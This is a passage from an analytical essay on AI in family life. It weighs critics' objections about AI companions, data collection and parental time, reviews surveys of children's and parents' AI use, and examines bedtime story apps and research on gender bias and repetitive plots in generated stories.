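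Kurian named the paper *'No, Alexa, No!'* after a mother's shout in December 2021. Her ten-year-old daughter had asked an Amazon Echo for a challenge, and Alexa suggested plugging a phone charger halfway into a socket and touching a coin to the exposed prongs. The girl did not try it, and Amazon said it had corrected the error. Alexa had found the stunt on a web page warning against it. The incident happened before Amazon rebuilt Alexa around a large language model, so it is weak evidence about today's chatbots, and it has little to do with feelings. Alexa's software matched the word "challenge" but did not account for the fact that a child was asking or that the page described a danger. Much the same kind of failure led Miko 3 to give directions to the matches four years later.

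Engineers can do a lot to prevent dangerous answers, for example by telling the model that its user is a child, but they can't make it care about the child. I think most critics would accept that whether this matters depends on what the company claims about the product. Nobody objects that a picture book doesn't care about its reader, because no picture book is sold as a child's best friend. The attachment objection is therefore strongest against companies that market their chatbots as friends, which they could quickly stop doing. Kurian's paper offers 28 questions that developers, teachers and parents can use to judge whether a product is safe for children. She does not propose keeping children away from AI.

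### Who makes up the story

Franz and Linn think the great advantage of a teddy bear that cannot speak is that a child has to speak for it. The child decides what the bear wants, supplies both sides of the conversation, and can use it to try out a role or work through a fright. Children develop imagination by doing this work themselves, so an AI toy that supplies half of the conversation gives them less practice.

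The argument seems right about a toy that steers the conversation, but it doesn't cover every use of AI in play. Josh's six-year-old daughter makes up stories with him and has ChatGPT illustrate them. Ben Kreiter, a father of three in Michigan, liked seeing pictures of things his children could imagine but not yet draw. In both cases the children supplied the ideas and an adult sat beside them. But Kreiter's children were asking to make pictures every day, and he later decided that he didn't know enough about the effects to let them be "the guinea pigs".

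Realistic generated pictures can also convince young children that imaginary things exist. A four-year-old in Boston asked his father, John, whether there was such a thing as a monster-fire truck, a cross between two of his favourite vehicles. John used Google's AI to make a photorealistic image of one. The boy then had a furious argument with his seven-year-old sister because he took the image as proof that the truck existed. If John had drawn the truck by hand, the boy would still have had a picture of it and would have known where it came from.

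Adults may also lose some practice in making decisions and asking other people for help. The psychologist Robyn Koslowitz tells Fast Company that parents today are full of self-doubt, that chatbots sometimes take decisions away from them, and that people learn discernment only by relying on their own judgement. Hess adds in the same article that parents form bonds by asking friends, neighbours and relatives for help. A mother who asks ChatGPT about biting instead gets a faster answer but misses a chance to form those bonds.

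I find this more persuasive as a description of a habit than as an argument against asking any single question. There may be no woman next door, or it may be three in the morning. Parents have also always read other people's books aloud, and most were never going to write the stories that an app promises to write for them. The loss is real for the father who used to make up stories about a badger and now uses the app instead.

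A chatbot can also help a parent prepare to talk with a child. On Good Morning America, a mother named French said that AI doesn't always give her the best answers on subjects such as failure or rejection, but gives her "a place to start with harder conversations". She then has the conversation herself, using the judgement that Koslowitz wants parents to keep.

Xu and Andrew McStay, who studies technology and society at Bangor University, think that AI could enrich childhood if developers built it to do so. Xu's daughter uses a reading program that Xu designed. Xu's ten-year-old son has a version of ChatGPT that helps with maths without giving him the answers, and Xu reads his transcripts. Most parents can't arrange this at home as a professor can, and few companies do it for them. Brookings' *What happens when the toy talks back?* accepts that some AI toys may be valuable for learning, but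 criticises companies for rushing them to market with little knowledge of how children learn.

### What companies gain inside the home

An assistant that knows the whole family is more useful than one that knows only a parent's calendar, so companies have a reason to collect as much as they can, including information about children who never agreed to share it. Companies also benefit when a family depends on their product. Critics conclude that a helpful assistant brings into the home a company whose interests differ from the family's.

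Tsiao repeats the old saying that people who don't pay for a product are probably the product. The law professor Gaia Bernstein argues more carefully on the podcast Keen On America that social media and games taught companies to give products away and earn money by collecting data and keeping people online. She says AI companions take this a step further. McStay suspects the same motive when a chatbot responds at length to a child's unhappiness.

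The motive, however, depends on how a company makes money. Curio sells its toys for $99 each. A toy maker that rents its language model pays for every exchange, so a child who talks all afternoon costs it money. Amazon earns the same subscription fee however long the bedtime story lasts. Bernstein's account fits free chatbots best. Paying doesn't guarantee privacy, since a company can charge a family and still collect its data.

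Parents may reply that their email provider already has the football club's messages and the dentist's reminders. That is true, but an assistant of the kind Altman described would combine them with the children's interests and keep adding to the record. QbitAI asks whether everyone in the family has agreed to the upload, and whether a child who grows up can delete what a parent left behind. Companies could address both questions with better settings, and lawmakers could require them to. The data objection is therefore easier to meet than the one about affection, because a family could solve the problem without giving up the product.

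Dependence is harder to judge, though the history of earlier alarms offers some reassurance. The Guardian recounts that a century ago, mothers in Arizona worried that radio programmes were "overstimulating, frightening and emotionally overwhelming" for children. Later generations worried about television and tablets. Children grew up with all of them, and some television was good for them. This history is a reason to distrust one's first reaction to a new device, but not to assume that the device is harmless, since few parents would now call the worries about social media foolish. Suskind answers that AI is a different kind of technology because it can reply to a child's fears, which radio and television could not.

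### Selling help to parents who lack time

On 28 November 2026 the left-wing news site Truthout published *DaddyGPT?*, an essay Kral (2026) wrote with Carrie Freshour and Jiemin Tina Wei. They argue that technology companies are seeking more revenue by pushing AI on overworked and underpaid parents. Their examples include Altman's podcast and Meta's StoryKit.

Other critics add that parents are short of time because of long hours, low pay and expensive childcare, none of which an app changes. The Straits Times' *Can AI apps be a mum's second brain?* (2026) gives a small example. Lisa Green, a medical resident in Kansas City, had not realised that her son's library books were due on a different day each week, according to a rotating schedule on paper. He came home upset because he could not borrow another book. An AI organiser can read such a schedule and send a reminder, but a school could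 also make books due on the same day every week.

Defenders of family assistants draw the opposite conclusion from the same facts. Slaughter and Patel Thompson (2024) wrote that most American families cannot afford the full cost of care, that care workers earn too little, and that parents' duties have multiplied. They saw this as a reason to build AI that helps families. Avni Patel Thompson has a stake in the matter, as Ipsos' *How AI can (maybe?) make parenting roles more equal* introduces her as the founder of Milo, a family assistant backed by OpenAI. But an essay for the Partnership on AI, by a mother who describes herself as overwhelmed, also links parents' interest in these tools to the lack of affordable childcare, paid leave and equal pay in the United States.

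The two sides disagree about what would happen without the apps. If parents' exhaustion would otherwise turn into political pressure for better childcare, then an app that makes exhaustion bearable does harm by weakening that pressure, and its users don't see it. None of these writers shows that this happens, and it seems at least as likely that exhausted parents have no energy for politics. Dishwasher makers also profit from tired parents, and few people object to that. In the meantime, the mother of a five-year-old needs help this week.

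Unequal access to human help is a better reason to worry. On a University of Chicago podcast, Suskind warned that human connection could become a "luxury good", with responsive technology as a "good enough replacement" for everyone else. She also thinks AI could help close gaps between rich and poor children. Both are possible, depending again on what the AI replaces. A child who would otherwise have no reading tutor gains from an AI one, but a nursery that buys talking bears so that it can employ fewer people is making the kind of replacement Suskind fears.

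An assistant also doesn't necessarily divide the work more evenly between parents. Carman Neustaedter, A.J. Bernheim Brush and Saul Greenberg interviewed 44 families for a 2009 study and found that a mother was the main scheduler in 41. Axios' *AI is triaging mothers' hidden labor* (2025) reports that this work still falls mostly on women. A mother may welcome an app that helps her remember everything, but it also makes it easier for the father to keep leaving that work to her.

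### Planning the day and speaking for the parent

Hally Peck, a mother of two who, like her husband, works full time, gave Business Insider a good short defence of AI in family life. She uses an AI assistant to manage work schedules, school, activities, birthday reminders and childcare, because time is her family's scarcest resource. Her remarks don't conflict with Hirsch's, although 凤凰网 contrasts the two. None of these uses involves AI talking to her children, and she could use the time saved to follow Hirsch's advice.

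In 2007, Scott Davidoff, Min Kyung Lee, Anind Dey and John Zimmerman of Carnegie Mellon University came across a similar boundary while studying what a smart home might do for families in which both parents worked. They found that children's activities left these parents with a heavy load of messages and arrangements. The researchers then had parents act out scenes with imaginary technology, including one in which the house helped a couple settle who would collect their daughter. The families did not want this help, because the work it saved was not worth the risk of losing the tact with which they handled such requests themselves.

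The exercise tested design ideas before anyone built them, so it shows how parents felt about an imagined system but not how living with a real one would affect them. Parents have also since grown used to much stranger technology. Still, the exercise helps show what these parents objected to. They were happy to have help with information, but they wanted to keep talking to each other and didn't want software to deal with a person on their behalf, even over something as dull as a lift home.

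Altman's proposal starts with planning for the parent and moves on to a podcast for the child. Connecting the calendars raises the objections about data and about selling apps to people who need childcare. It has little to do with attachment or a child's imagination, because the child never interacts with the software. The displacement objection is strongest for the podcast, which takes the parent's place while parent and child are sitting in the same car. A recording can't answer, so it is less likely than a talking toy to seem like a friend. With the toy, the main concerns are attachment and the loss of invention, and displacement depends on whether anyone was available to play.

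On a podcast from Children and Screens, Suskind advises parents to choose tools that enhance parenting and avoid those that replace it. Altman's idea would meet this standard with a small change, if ChatGPT sent the parent a note before the drive with the time of the match and a question to ask about it. QbitAI suggests something similar, and adds that software can ask a child whether the match was fun but cannot care about the answer.

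## What parents and children report

The weight of the objections depends partly on how many children use AI and how young they are. In surveys from 2025 and 2026, the share of children who use AI ranges from 3 to 86 percent. Differences in the children's ages explain much of that range, and differences in question wording explain much of the rest.

### How many children use AI

Few parents of young children report chatbot use. Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American institute, asked parents about one child aged 12 or younger for *How Parents Manage Screen Time for Kids* (2025). Of those with a child aged 5 to 7, 3 percent said the child ever used a chatbot. About four in ten parents in the whole survey said their child used a voice assistant such as Siri or Alexa. Pew counted chatbots and voice assistants separately, which is harder to justify now that Amazon has rebuilt Alexa around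 a language model.

Chatbot use rises steeply towards the end of primary school. EconoTimes' *Survey Finds 67% of U.S. Children Ages 9 to 17 Have Tried* (2026) describes a Common Sense Media survey in which 36 percent of 9-year-olds and 73 percent of 13-year-olds had ever used a chatbot or an AI companion (a chatbot designed to act as a friend). But only about 9 percent of all the 9- to 12-year-olds had used one on the day they answered, typically for an hour.

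*How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reports that 64 percent of American teenagers used chatbots in autumn 2025. Growth may be slowing. The Family Online Safety Institute (FOSI, 2026) reports that AI use among US children aged 10 to 17 rose by 13 percentage points between autumn 2024 and autumn 2025, then stayed almost level at 72 percent in spring 2026.

Ofcom, the British communications regulator, reports in *Younger phone owners, the rise of AI, and consumption over creation* (2026) that over half of children aged 8 to 17 use AI. LSE (2026) puts the figure at around seven in ten in a study of 17 European countries. *Who's Raising Our Children—Parents or AI?* (Leaver, 2026) gives a higher figure for Australia, from a survey by the country's online safety regulator. The table also includes *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), Common Sense Media's first census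 of AI use.

| Source | When | Who answered | What counted as use | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | May 2025 | 3,054 US parents of children aged 12 and under | Child ever uses chatbots | 3% at ages 5–7, 7% at 8–10, 15% at 11–12 |
| McClain and colleagues | Sept–Oct 2025 | 1,458 US teenagers aged 13–17 | Uses chatbots | 64% |
| Common Sense Media | March 2026 | 1,204 US children aged 9–17 | Uses or interacts with any AI | 86% |
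| Common Sense Media | March 2026 | The same children | Has used a chatbot | 67% overall, 58% at ages 9–12 |
| EconoTimes | April–May 2026 | 1,211 US children aged 9–17 | Has ever used a chatbot or companion | 49% at ages 9–12 |
| FOSI | March–April 2026 | Children aged 10–17 in the US and Australia | Used generative AI in the past week | 38% |
| Ofcom | Published May 2026 | UK children aged 8–17 | Uses AI | 56% overall, 66% at ages 16–17 |
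| LSE | Published February 2026 | More than 25,000 children in 17 European countries | Uses some form of generative AI | About 70% |
| Leaver | Early 2026 | 1,950 Australians aged 10–17 | Has used an AI assistant | 78% |

The highest figure in the table, 86 percent, depends on a broad definition of AI. Before answering, the children read a description that covered chatbots, the summaries at the top of Google's results, image generators and writing aids such as Grammarly. Three-quarters had used the search summaries, which appear automatically. FOSI's much lower figure for children, 38 percent, covers only the past week.

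Children may also use AI without knowing it. According to LSE, many European children never chose to start using AI, because companies added it to search engines, messaging services and social media they already used. A teenager in Serbia thought they had first used it on Snapchat, where they didn't have to install anything. Children who haven't noticed that they use AI will answer no when asked about it, unless researchers first explain what counts. A broad definition therefore gives a better estimate of how many children come across AI, but figures on chatbot use matter more for the objections about affection and lost conversation.

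The figures also depend on whether parents or children answer. In May 2025, 15 percent of parents of 11- and 12-year-olds said their child used chatbots. Ten months later, 58 percent of children aged 9 to 12 told Common Sense Media they had used one. Use surely grew in the meantime, but it is unlikely to have nearly quadrupled, especially since the second group was younger on average. Within weeks of that census, Common Sense Media's next survey put the share for the same age group at 49 percent, even though its question also covered companions, which should if anything have raised the figure. Any of these percentages could easily be off by several points.

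### What children use it for

In the March census, the most common uses of AI among children who had used it were entertainment (89 percent) and schoolwork (85 percent). Thirty-seven percent had discussed their feelings or personal problems with it, and a quarter of those sometimes felt that AI understood them better than most people do. Yet when Common Sense Media asked all the children whom they would go to first with such a problem, 56 percent chose a trusted adult, 32 percent a friend and 5 percent a chatbot.

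Other surveys give very different figures for emotional use. McClain and colleagues found that 12 percent of American teenagers had sought emotional support or advice from a chatbot, and Ofcom found that 11 percent of British children had used AI as someone to talk to or "as a friend". The Jed Foundation, an American mental health charity, surveyed 5,560 students and found that 57 percent had turned to AI when they were sad, stressed, lonely or overwhelmed. EconoTimes notes that the students' 21 schools all take part in the foundation's programmes, so the sample does not represent the country. The foundation's question was also broader than one about "emotional support", because stress and overwhelm cover much more of school life.

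Lonelier children use AI more. Of those who used it daily, 54 percent felt lonely at least some of the time, compared with 33 percent of those who used it less than once a month or never. Common Sense Media acknowledges that a single survey can't show whether AI makes children lonely, lonely children turn to AI, or something else causes both.

### How many parents use AI for parenting

Lurie Children's, a Chicago hospital, surveyed 1,004 US parents of children under 18 in April 2026 for *AI and Parenting*. It found that 81 percent had used AI for help with "parenting tasks", which included meal plans and grocery lists as well as medical information and advice on behaviour. Zero to Three, an early childhood nonprofit, surveyed about 2,200 parents of children aged 1 to 5 the same year. *Parents take a broad approach when seeking trusted child-rearing advice* (Samuels, 2026) reports that 18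 percent of them got advice from AI, and that 76 percent of those found it helpful. Nearly half of the parents relied on their own mothers for trusted advice.

A father who uses ChatGPT to write his shopping list counts in the first survey but not in the second, so both figures may be roughly right. The Lurie Children's figure is still the weaker one, because the hospital does not explain how it found its respondents or whether it weighted the answers to match the population. Its finding that 90 percent of parents say AI makes parenting easier is also suspiciously favorable compared with other polls. Sensor Tower's estimate of ChatGPT use among parents can't show which figure is more accurate, because it covers use for any purpose.

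In August 2026 several news reports called AI a "third parent". ZN.ua's *Штучний інтелект стає третім батьком для мільйонів сімей у США*, a Ukrainian account of a Business Insider article, says AI is becoming one for millions of American families. The phrase rests on interviews with parents, developers and researchers, and on a Pew finding that about half of American men and women regularly use chatbots. That finding covers adults in general and use for any purpose. Pew Research Center's *1 in 3 adults under 50 say they use AI chatbots daily* (2026) reports that 34 percent of adults aged 30 to 49 use them daily, again for any purpose. Millions of American parents have very probably asked a chatbot about their children, but that isn't evidence that chatbots have become anything like a third parent to them.

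### Whether parents trust the advice

In a 2024 study, psychologists at the University of Kansas gave 116 parents short texts on subjects such as infant sleep and nutrition, some written by ChatGPT and others by health professionals. The parents were not told which were which, and many could not tell the difference. Where their ratings differed, they tended to find ChatGPT's text more trustworthy and accurate. The study did not test whether the advice was correct. Chatbots have improved a great deal since then, and their writing is probably no easier to spot.

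Parents are much warier when they know in advance that AI would do the work. *Mental health chatbots for kids?* (Powell, 2026) describes a survey in *JAMA Pediatrics* of 572 US parents of children aged 5 to 17, conducted in November 2025. It found that 76 percent were "not too comfortable" or "not comfortable at all" with AI-led therapy for their child. Parents cared most about accurate diagnosis, empathy, a professional's recommendation and privacy, and less about cost or waiting times. Everyday use of chatbots made no difference to their comfort. Those whose child had received behavioural therapy in the past year were more open to AI-led therapy, perhaps because they knew how hard it is to get an appointment.

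In the Lurie Children's survey, 31 percent of parents had followed AI advice over their own instincts. Of those, 30 percent did so on a health question, or about 9 percent of all parents surveyed. It is unclear how often the AI was right and the instinct wrong. Half the parents said they always double-check the advice before following it, though people tend to overstate this kind of diligence.

### What parents want and fear

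Parents find some uses of chatbots much more acceptable than others. Pew Research Center's *What parents say about their teen's AI use* reports an autumn 2025 survey of 1,458 US parents of teenagers. About eight in ten would be fine with their teenager using a chatbot to look for information, and six in ten with help on schoolwork. Fewer than a third would be fine with casual conversation, and 18 percent with emotional support or advice. Among lower-income parents, three in ten would accept emotional support or advice. This may be partly because therapy is harder for these families to afford, but Pew did not ask why.

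Common Sense Media's *AI in the Toy Box* (2026) draws on a nationally representative survey of 1,004 US parents of children up to the age of 8, which the research firm SSRS dates to December 2025. Nearly half had bought an AI toy or considered buying one, but the figure does not separate the two groups. More than eight in ten worried about toys collecting their child's personal information. According to Common Sense Media, 22 percent wanted an AI toy to serve as a companion and 56 percent did not.

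The British Standards Institution found that half of UK children aged 16 and under own an AI-enabled toy or learning device. The Independent's *New survey reveals half of UK children own AI-enabled toy or device* (2026) reports that 47 percent of parents thought their child would be better off without access to AI. But 54 percent would let a child play with an AI toy unsupervised, more than would let a child play outdoors unsupervised.

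Interviews can explain some of these preferences. Yuling Sun and colleagues interviewed 17 parents of children aged 3 to 6 for a 2024 study of AI tools that tell and read stories. The parents found the tools engaging but still short of what they wanted from storytelling with a small child. Seventeen parents are too few to show how common that view is, but they had thought about particular products, while many poll respondents are reacting only to the word "AI".

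In a February 2026 poll of 1,511 US parents, eight in ten wanted more guardrails on AI for their children (Vilcarino, *How Do Parents Want Schools to Handle AI?*, 2026). Common Sense Media's *What Kids and Families Think About AI Across the EU* (2026) found that 77 percent of European parents supported strong regulation, but only 17 percent said they knew much about AI safety features.

Many of the sponsors have a cause, and it shows most in how they present the answers. The National Parents Union, an American advocacy group, commissioned the February poll and two later ones. Its *Protect and Prepare, Not Ban and Abandon* (2026) argues that parents don't want bans, yet its September poll of 1,528 parents found 71 percent in favour of banning students' use of chatbots during the school day. The group publishes that figure and explains it as a wish for supervision, since 77 percent also wanted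 schools to teach children to use AI well, but a campaigner for a ban could quote the same poll. Common Sense Media released its toy survey on the same day as its advice to keep AI toys away from children of 5 and under, and the British Standards Institution's business is writing product standards.

### How well parents know what their children do

In FOSI's spring 2026 survey, 27 percent of parents said their child had used generative AI in the past week, while 38 percent of children said they had. Сизов attributes the 27 percent to American parents, but FOSI did not specify a country in its announcement. Ipsos surveyed 1,000 parents and 1,000 children in the United States and 1,003 of each in Australia. That makes 4,006 individuals, although FOSI advertises more than 4,000 families. FOSI did not weight the results and says they reflect only the people who answered. Disney and TikTok supported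 the research, and FOSI's members include Google and Amazon.

The 11-point gap is the widest that FOSI found, but parents also underestimated their children's scrolling and posting on social media, by 8 points each. Parents sometimes guess too high. MadeForMums describes an earlier FOSI survey in which 25 percent of parents thought their child had been reading books and articles online, but only 19 percent of children had. Parents may overestimate the activities they approve of and underestimate the ones they don't.

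Pew's autumn 2025 survey suggests that many parents are unsure whether their teenager uses chatbots, rather than mistaken about it. In the survey, 64 percent of teenagers said they used chatbots, while 51 percent of parents said their teenager did. Only 18 percent of parents said their teenager did not, and about three in ten weren't sure. Reporting only the 51 percent would make the other parents seem less informed than they are.

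Children's own answers are also imperfect. SSRS reached the children in the March census through their parents, and Ipsos did the same with Pew's teenagers, and a child may leave something out when a parent has just handed over the laptop. People also misjudge their own abilities. Ofcom found that 52 percent of British teenagers were confident they could recognise AI-generated content, but a quarter of those confident teenagers failed to pick out the AI-generated image in a test.

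In the March census, 17 percent of children who used chatbots said one had shown or told them something that wasn't OK or wasn't meant for their age. Only a third of them had told a trusted adult about the latest occasion. Because many children don't tell an adult, it isn't reassuring that very few parents report unsuitable remarks from an AI toy. Forty-four percent of children also said no parent had talked to them about using AI safely.

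### Hirsch's reply and the polls

Parents are divided over AI in family life, although the reaction to Altman's podcast idea suggested that hardly anyone wanted it. YouGov, a polling company, surveyed 1,099 and 1,082 US adults in two online polls between 31 March and 5 April 2026. Of the parents with children under 18, 37 percent thought it was a good idea for parents to ask AI tools for parenting advice, and 40 percent thought it was a bad idea. This is effectively a tie, because the published percentages imply that each sample included only a little over 200 parents, roughly a fifth of the total. Other adults were more hostile, with 52 percent against, and the reaction on X could have come from them as well as from parents.

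Parents were less willing to let children use AI tools themselves. Thirty percent called it a good idea and 42 percent a bad one. Fathers were more favorable than mothers on both questions, but the groups were too small to measure the difference precisely.

Survey respondents agree with the critics most clearly about machines as friends. Parents mostly reject AI toys as companions and chatbots as a source of emotional support, and their worry about children's data is just as widespread. In the Lurie Children's survey, only 17 percent named AI replacing human interaction as their top concern, behind misinformation at 23 percent and a decline in critical thinking at 30 percent. Zero to Three's survey gives some support to the argument that apps are a poor answer to a shortage of time and childcare, since the parents of small children who responded wanted paid parental leave and universal pre-kindergarten.

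Parents can also be open to AI advice and dislike the podcast. A mother who asks ChatGPT about a rash is among YouGov's 37 percent, but she may still think Altman should talk to his children in the car.

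## AI bedtime stories: how the apps work and what studies found

A parent who would never give a child an AI companion may still happily use a story generator that an adult controls. Researchers have examined the stories that language models write and, in separate experiments, what children learn when a machine reads to them. They have studied the apps parents can install much less, so anyone judging those apps has to rely on research on other software.

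### Making a story in StoryKit

To make a bedtime story with Meta's StoryKit, a parent first creates the hero by typing a description or uploading a photograph. The photograph can show a child's favourite person or toy, according to Jha (2026) in *Meta tests StoryKit AI App for personalised children's bedtime stories*, or the child, according to PCWPlus' *A Meta AI már esti mesét is tud olvasni a gyerekednek*. The parent then picks a setting or describes one, such as an underwater kingdom, and chooses a lesson, such as empathy. The app produces the story with pictures, narration and music.

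Google describes one way to build such a product, with an app called Storybooks as the example. Gemini writes a ten-page story and then a description of a picture for each page, and the app sends each description to Imagen, Google's image generator. An image generator used this way receives only the description, so all ten descriptions have to mention the rabbit's missing ear, or some pictures may show the rabbit with both ears. A photograph can help, because some image generators accept a picture as a model for the character. StoryKit probably runs on Muse Spark, the model behind Meta's main assistant, though Hall does not confirm it.

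An earlier Amazon feature, Create with Alexa, left less to the software. *Amazon Echo Uses Generative AI to Create Bedtime Stories* describes how users chose a setting, a hero, a main colour and a tone from prompts on the screen. A language model then wrote five to ten lines across five scenes, and a second model picked a background for each scene from a library of pictures made by people and by AI. Amazon's staff could therefore check every background in advance, as Mattel's staff could check Hello Barbie's recorded lines.

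During the pilot, Meta admits only people aged 18 and over. The app has safety filters and a PIN. It has no advertisements, in-app purchases or social features, so users cannot post stories publicly or follow anyone. Parents can use downloaded stories offline. PCWPlus still advises parents to check each story before a child sees it. StoryKit makes this fairly easy, because a parent can skim the text in a minute before playing the narrated version.

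It is much harder to find out what happens to the photographs. StoryKit's privacy label on the App Store lists photos, videos, contact details, identifiers and usage data as information that Meta may collect and link to the user. Such labels don't give a storage period, and a parent can't learn from them whether Meta deletes a picture once the character has been created or uses it to train models. A picture of the daughter reveals more than a picture of a one-eared rabbit, and typing a description avoids the need to upload either.

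Stuff, a South African technology site, points out with heavy sarcasm that parents can already personalise a story by changing the names in an existing one. This costs nothing, but it doesn't produce pictures to match.

### Smaller apps

Small developers offer similar apps, which differ considerably in who reads the story and who is supposed to check it. In the App Store listing *AI Story Maker for Kids*, StoryCraft's developer asks parents to preview the stories before reading them because AI writes them all. But the developer also recommends the app there for "solo exploration", and a child using it alone will get the story before anyone has previewed it.

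StoryTimeBuddy runs its AI on the phone or tablet, according to the App Store's *AI Story Creator for Kids*, so a child's photograph or recorded voice need not leave the device. However, only a fairly small language model fits on a phone. The app can read aloud in several voices, including a robot and a "grandma", and highlights each word as it reads. Storyleo lets parents download a story as an audio file to play before bed, according to the App Store's *Storyleo*.

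*Snoozly*, an app on the App Store, goes furthest in replacing the reader. It advertises a copy of the parent's voice that reads to the child "even when you're not there". This may comfort a child whose mother works nights. She could also spend ten minutes recording herself reading a favourite book, without having her voice copied.

| App | Who reads the story | Data the developer may collect, by its own account | App Store age rating |
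|---|---|---|---|
| StoryKit | The app, or a parent from the text | Photos, videos, contact details, identifiers and usage data, which Meta can link to the user | 4+, though Meta admits only adults |
| StoryCraft | A parent, or the child alone | Identifiers, usage data and diagnostics, not linked to the user | 16+ |
| StoryTimeBuddy | The app, in a choice of voices | None | 4+ |
| Storyleo | The app, from an audio file, or a parent | Diagnostics, not linked to the user | 4+ |

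The age ratings don't help parents much. They cover an app's content, so 4+ may be right for StoryKit's stories but still mislead a parent about who should operate the app. StoryCraft is rated 16+, although it advertises stories for toddlers.

### Stories for sons and stories for daughters

*Once Upon a Bias* (Muthukumarana, Godaliyadda and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models write different bedtime stories for boys and girls. The researchers asked 16 models from the Llama, Mistral, Qwen, Gemma, GPT and Claude families for stories of 100 to 200 words. Each request gave the child's gender, one of 12 storytellers, such as a mother or grandfather, and one of 35 countries as the family's origin, but not what the child liked. After removing refusals and failed attempts, the researchers had 62,873 stories.

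They then counted words from dictionaries compiled by psychologists, including one for agency (roughly, acting and achieving) and one for communion (warmth and belonging). Stories for sons contained 8.5 percent more agency words and 6.7 percent fewer communion words than stories for daughters. Words for assertiveness were 18.9 percent more common in stories for sons, and words for sociability were 14.4 percent less common. Stories for sons had more agency words and fewer communion words for every storyteller and every country.

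A 150-word story would contain about 5.2 agency words for a son and 4.8 for a daughter, a difference too small for a parent to notice. Over a year of nightly stories, the gap would add up to about 150 words. Career words were more than twice as common in stories for sons, but the whole collection contained only 320 of them, so this result means little by itself.

Word counts are also an imperfect measure of what a story emphasizes. Three reviewers read 50 pairs of stories and judged which story in each pair emphasized communion (qualities such as warmth) more, and which emphasized agency (qualities such as assertiveness) more. Their judgments agreed fairly well with the word counts for communion, with a correlation of 0.67, where 1 would be perfect agreement. For agency the correlation was only 0.25, too weak to rule out chance. The study therefore shows that the models chose different words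 for sons, but it gives much weaker evidence that sons got more active heroes.

On average, the ratio of agency to communion words was 16 percent higher in stories for sons, but the bias varied by model. The ratio was about 50 percent higher for Claude Sonnet 4.6, while the difference for Mistral 7B was small and uncertain. Muthukumarana and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown that the stories harm children or that the models stereotype more than human authors do.

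*BIASEDTALES-ML* (Ouyang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) examined the settings and heroes of 349,920 children's stories, generated in eight languages by three small models that anyone can download. Qwen-3-8B wrote more often about forests and rivers when the request specified a boy, and about kitchens and gardens when it specified a girl. Stories about working-class children featured markets and diligence more often, while wealthy children were more often described as creative.

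The smallest of these models, Llama-3.2-1B, treated boys and girls almost alike. Ouyang and colleagues attribute this to its limited vocabulary and generic plots, which left little room for differences. An app that runs a small model on a phone might likewise seem fair mainly because its stories are bland. Llama-3.1-8B's pattern in English poorly predicted its pattern in several other languages, so tests in English are weak evidence about the stories a Mexican family would get in Spanish.

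*Investigating Gender Bias in LLM-Generated Stories via Psychological Stereotypes* (2025) examined which gender a model gave the characters when a request for a children's story included a stereotyped trait such as "over-emotional". Larger models tended to follow human stereotypes more closely.

Male characters also outnumber female ones when the characters are animals. Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026), in *Neutrality Bites*, had six models continue a story in which an animal announces that it must go to a river, farm, kitchen or store. In 23,800 continuations, the models called the animal "he" 40.6 percent of the time and "she" 2.2 percent. In the rest, they mostly wrote "it" or repeated the animal's name. More than half of the female animals were cats.

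The researchers compared these results with 1,327 people who had completed almost the same story for *The Pudding*, a data-journalism publication. People made the animal male 39.9 percent of the time, about as often as the models did, but they made it female more often, 13.4 percent of the time. The models wrote "it" or "the pig" where some people would have written "she", perhaps because developers had trained them to avoid assumptions about gender. *The Pudding*'s readers may not be typical storytellers, and the size of the gap could differ for parents.

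These results may not hold for models released since the studies, but newer models do not always balance male and female characters better. Of the six models Finkley and colleagues tested, GPT-5.1 made the highest share of its animals male, at 65.2 percent, and it was the newer of the two OpenAI models.

Parents can correct some of this. StoryKit asks for a hero, so the father can make the rabbit a girl and give her a submarine to repair. He has less control over the supporting characters, though he can read the story first and change a few pronouns when he reads it aloud. He would have to do the same with many printed books, since popular English-language picture books about animals have long favoured males too.

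### The same plot every night

An app can produce a new story every evening, but the plots may soon become familiar. In *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*, Rettberg and Wigers (2025) had OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini write 50 stories for each of 236 countries. In most of the 11,800 stories, someone living in or returning to a small town settled a minor conflict by rediscovering tradition and organising community events. *Echoes in AI* (Xu, Jojic and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-4 and LLaMA-3 also repeated plot elements across stories, and sometimes both models used the same ones.

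Newer models still tend to write stories with similar plots. In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, Thennal D K and Hatzel (2026) took 44 prompts from a Reddit forum for amateur writers, along with stories people had posted in reply, and gave the same prompts to ten models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2. Annotators read one story and decided which of two others had the more similar plot. When the first story was by a model and the choice was between a story by a different model and one by a person, they chose the model's story 91 percent of the time.

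The researchers also used software to make the same comparison for tens of thousands of sets of three stories. When a human story was compared with another human story and a model's story, the other human story was the closer match only 31 percent of the time. The models appear to use a sort of average plot, which resembles most human stories more than those stories resemble each other. Telling a model what to avoid or increasing the randomness of its choices made little difference.

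These were stories for a general readership. Children's stories could well be even more alike, especially if an app starts from a short menu of lessons, because there are only so many plots that teach a lesson such as sharing.

Familiar plots may not matter to a four-year-old who wants the same book every night. Jessica Horst and colleagues found in 2011 that three-year-olds learned more new words when they heard the same stories repeatedly than when they heard the words in different stories. But an app that generates a new story with a familiar plot provides neither exact repetition nor the surprise of a truly new story. Parents can get the benefit of repetition by saving a good story and reusing it.

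### Reading level and unsuitable content

There is less evidence on whether generated stories suit a child's reading level, and most of it is old. In 2023, Maria Valentini and colleagues found that several popular models could not keep their vocabulary simple enough for younger age groups. Today's models follow instructions much better, so this finding is best treated as out of date. A parent reading aloud can also replace or explain a hard word, while an app's automated narration can't detect that the child is lost.

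There is even less evidence on unsuitable content. In *Will the Prince Get True Love's Kiss?* (2023), a single annotator checked 30 pairs of generated stories for several faults, including material that might be inappropriate for children. That sample is too small to detect a rare fault reliably. If one story in a hundred were unsuitable, a sample of 60 would contain none more than half the time, but a family that used such an app every night would come across three or four in a year.

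Story generators probably carry less risk than open conversation because an adult chooses the subject and the child cannot steer the story towards matches or self-harm halfway through. This advantage is smaller in apps where a child supplies the ideas alone.

### Reading with questions

Children get more than a good story from being read to. In dialogic reading, the adult asks the child about the story and builds on the answers. A mother might stop at a picture and ask why the rabbit is hiding. If her son says "scared", she can answer that the rabbit is scared of the thunder, then ask her son what he does when it thunders. The child gradually tells more of the story.

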